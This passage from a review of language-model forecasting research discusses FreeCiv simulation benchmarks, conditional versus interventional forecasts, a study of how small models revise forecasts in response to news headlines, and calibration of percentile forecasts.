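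Errors in the conditional forecasts are another obstacle, because a forecaster estimates an effect by subtracting one conditional forecast from another. In FreeCiv, the average excess score of 0.119 corresponds to a typical error of about 34 percentage points, while the revealed facts changed the true probabilities by only 7 points on average. The errors cancel if both forecasts are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Otherwise, they could easily be larger than the effect.

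Interventions in FreeCiv could test the proposal, and the June 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim* includes a small trial. The researchers switched a civilisation's government to a republic in one experiment and gave a civilisation 500 gold in another. They report that taking the change into account improved all nine models' forecasts on average. However, each question had only one continuation of the game, so the researchers couldn't compare the forecasts with true probabilities.

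The clearest test of causal understanding would ask for both a conditional and an interventional forecast about the same event, but neither version of the benchmark does this. An extra 500 gold would be a good event to use. A civilisation that has earned the gold probably also has more cities and better trade, whereas one that receives it from the researchers may have neither. A model that understands this difference should expect the first civilisation to do better later. If it gives both the same forecast, it is treating a sign of success as its cause.

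### Revising forecasts when real news arrives

With real events, nobody knows how much a piece of news should change a forecast, so Yuan, Ding and Vlachos used human forecasters as the standard in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025). They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news headline, asked models for a forecast with and without the headline, and compared the difference with how the Metaculus crowd's forecast changed over the same period.

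Yuan and colleagues tested six small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models' forecasts changed in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or no change) only 22% to 35% of the time. Asking the models directly which way the news should move the forecast worked better, with the best model matching the crowd 49% of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but move too little. The claim about direction is generous, since random guessing among three options would be right a third of the time.

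However, the method may understate the models' ability. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, while any movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change, however small. If the crowd moved from 60% to 62%, a model could not report a matching change. The crowd may also have been reacting to something other than the headline, which the researchers selected by its similarity to a forecaster's comment.

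The best model's agreement on direction fell from 49% to 44% when it received every headline since the question opened instead of only the latest. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models give old and new reports equal weight or lose track in longer texts. The BLF scaffold is one attempt to solve this problem by keeping a running record of beliefs.

Small models revised their forecasts too little in response to real headlines, while the larger models in FreeCiv often revised theirs too much. Reinforcement learning reduced overreaction in Igoe and colleagues' biology model, and forecasting training might do the same in FreeCiv without teaching a model anything new about the game.

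*ForecastBench-Sim* tests whether one of the models' errors in FreeCiv, setting 75th percentiles too low, also occurs with real data. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. They did so 56% of the time in FreeCiv at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in forecasts of American measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962 at 20 weeks ahead. The measles figure is high partly because the researchers picked sizeable outbreaks and made the models forecast before the peak.

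They suggest training models on simulated worlds, which can supply any number of questions with known probabilities, but they don't test whether improvements from this training would transfer to real events. Such a test would be especially informative because games of FreeCiv contain no facts about real politics. If a model trained only on simulated worlds became better at separating real events that happen from those that don't, neither new political knowledge nor better calibration could explain the gain. The model would have learned a more general way of working out what leads to what, or at least a better way of weighing evidence.
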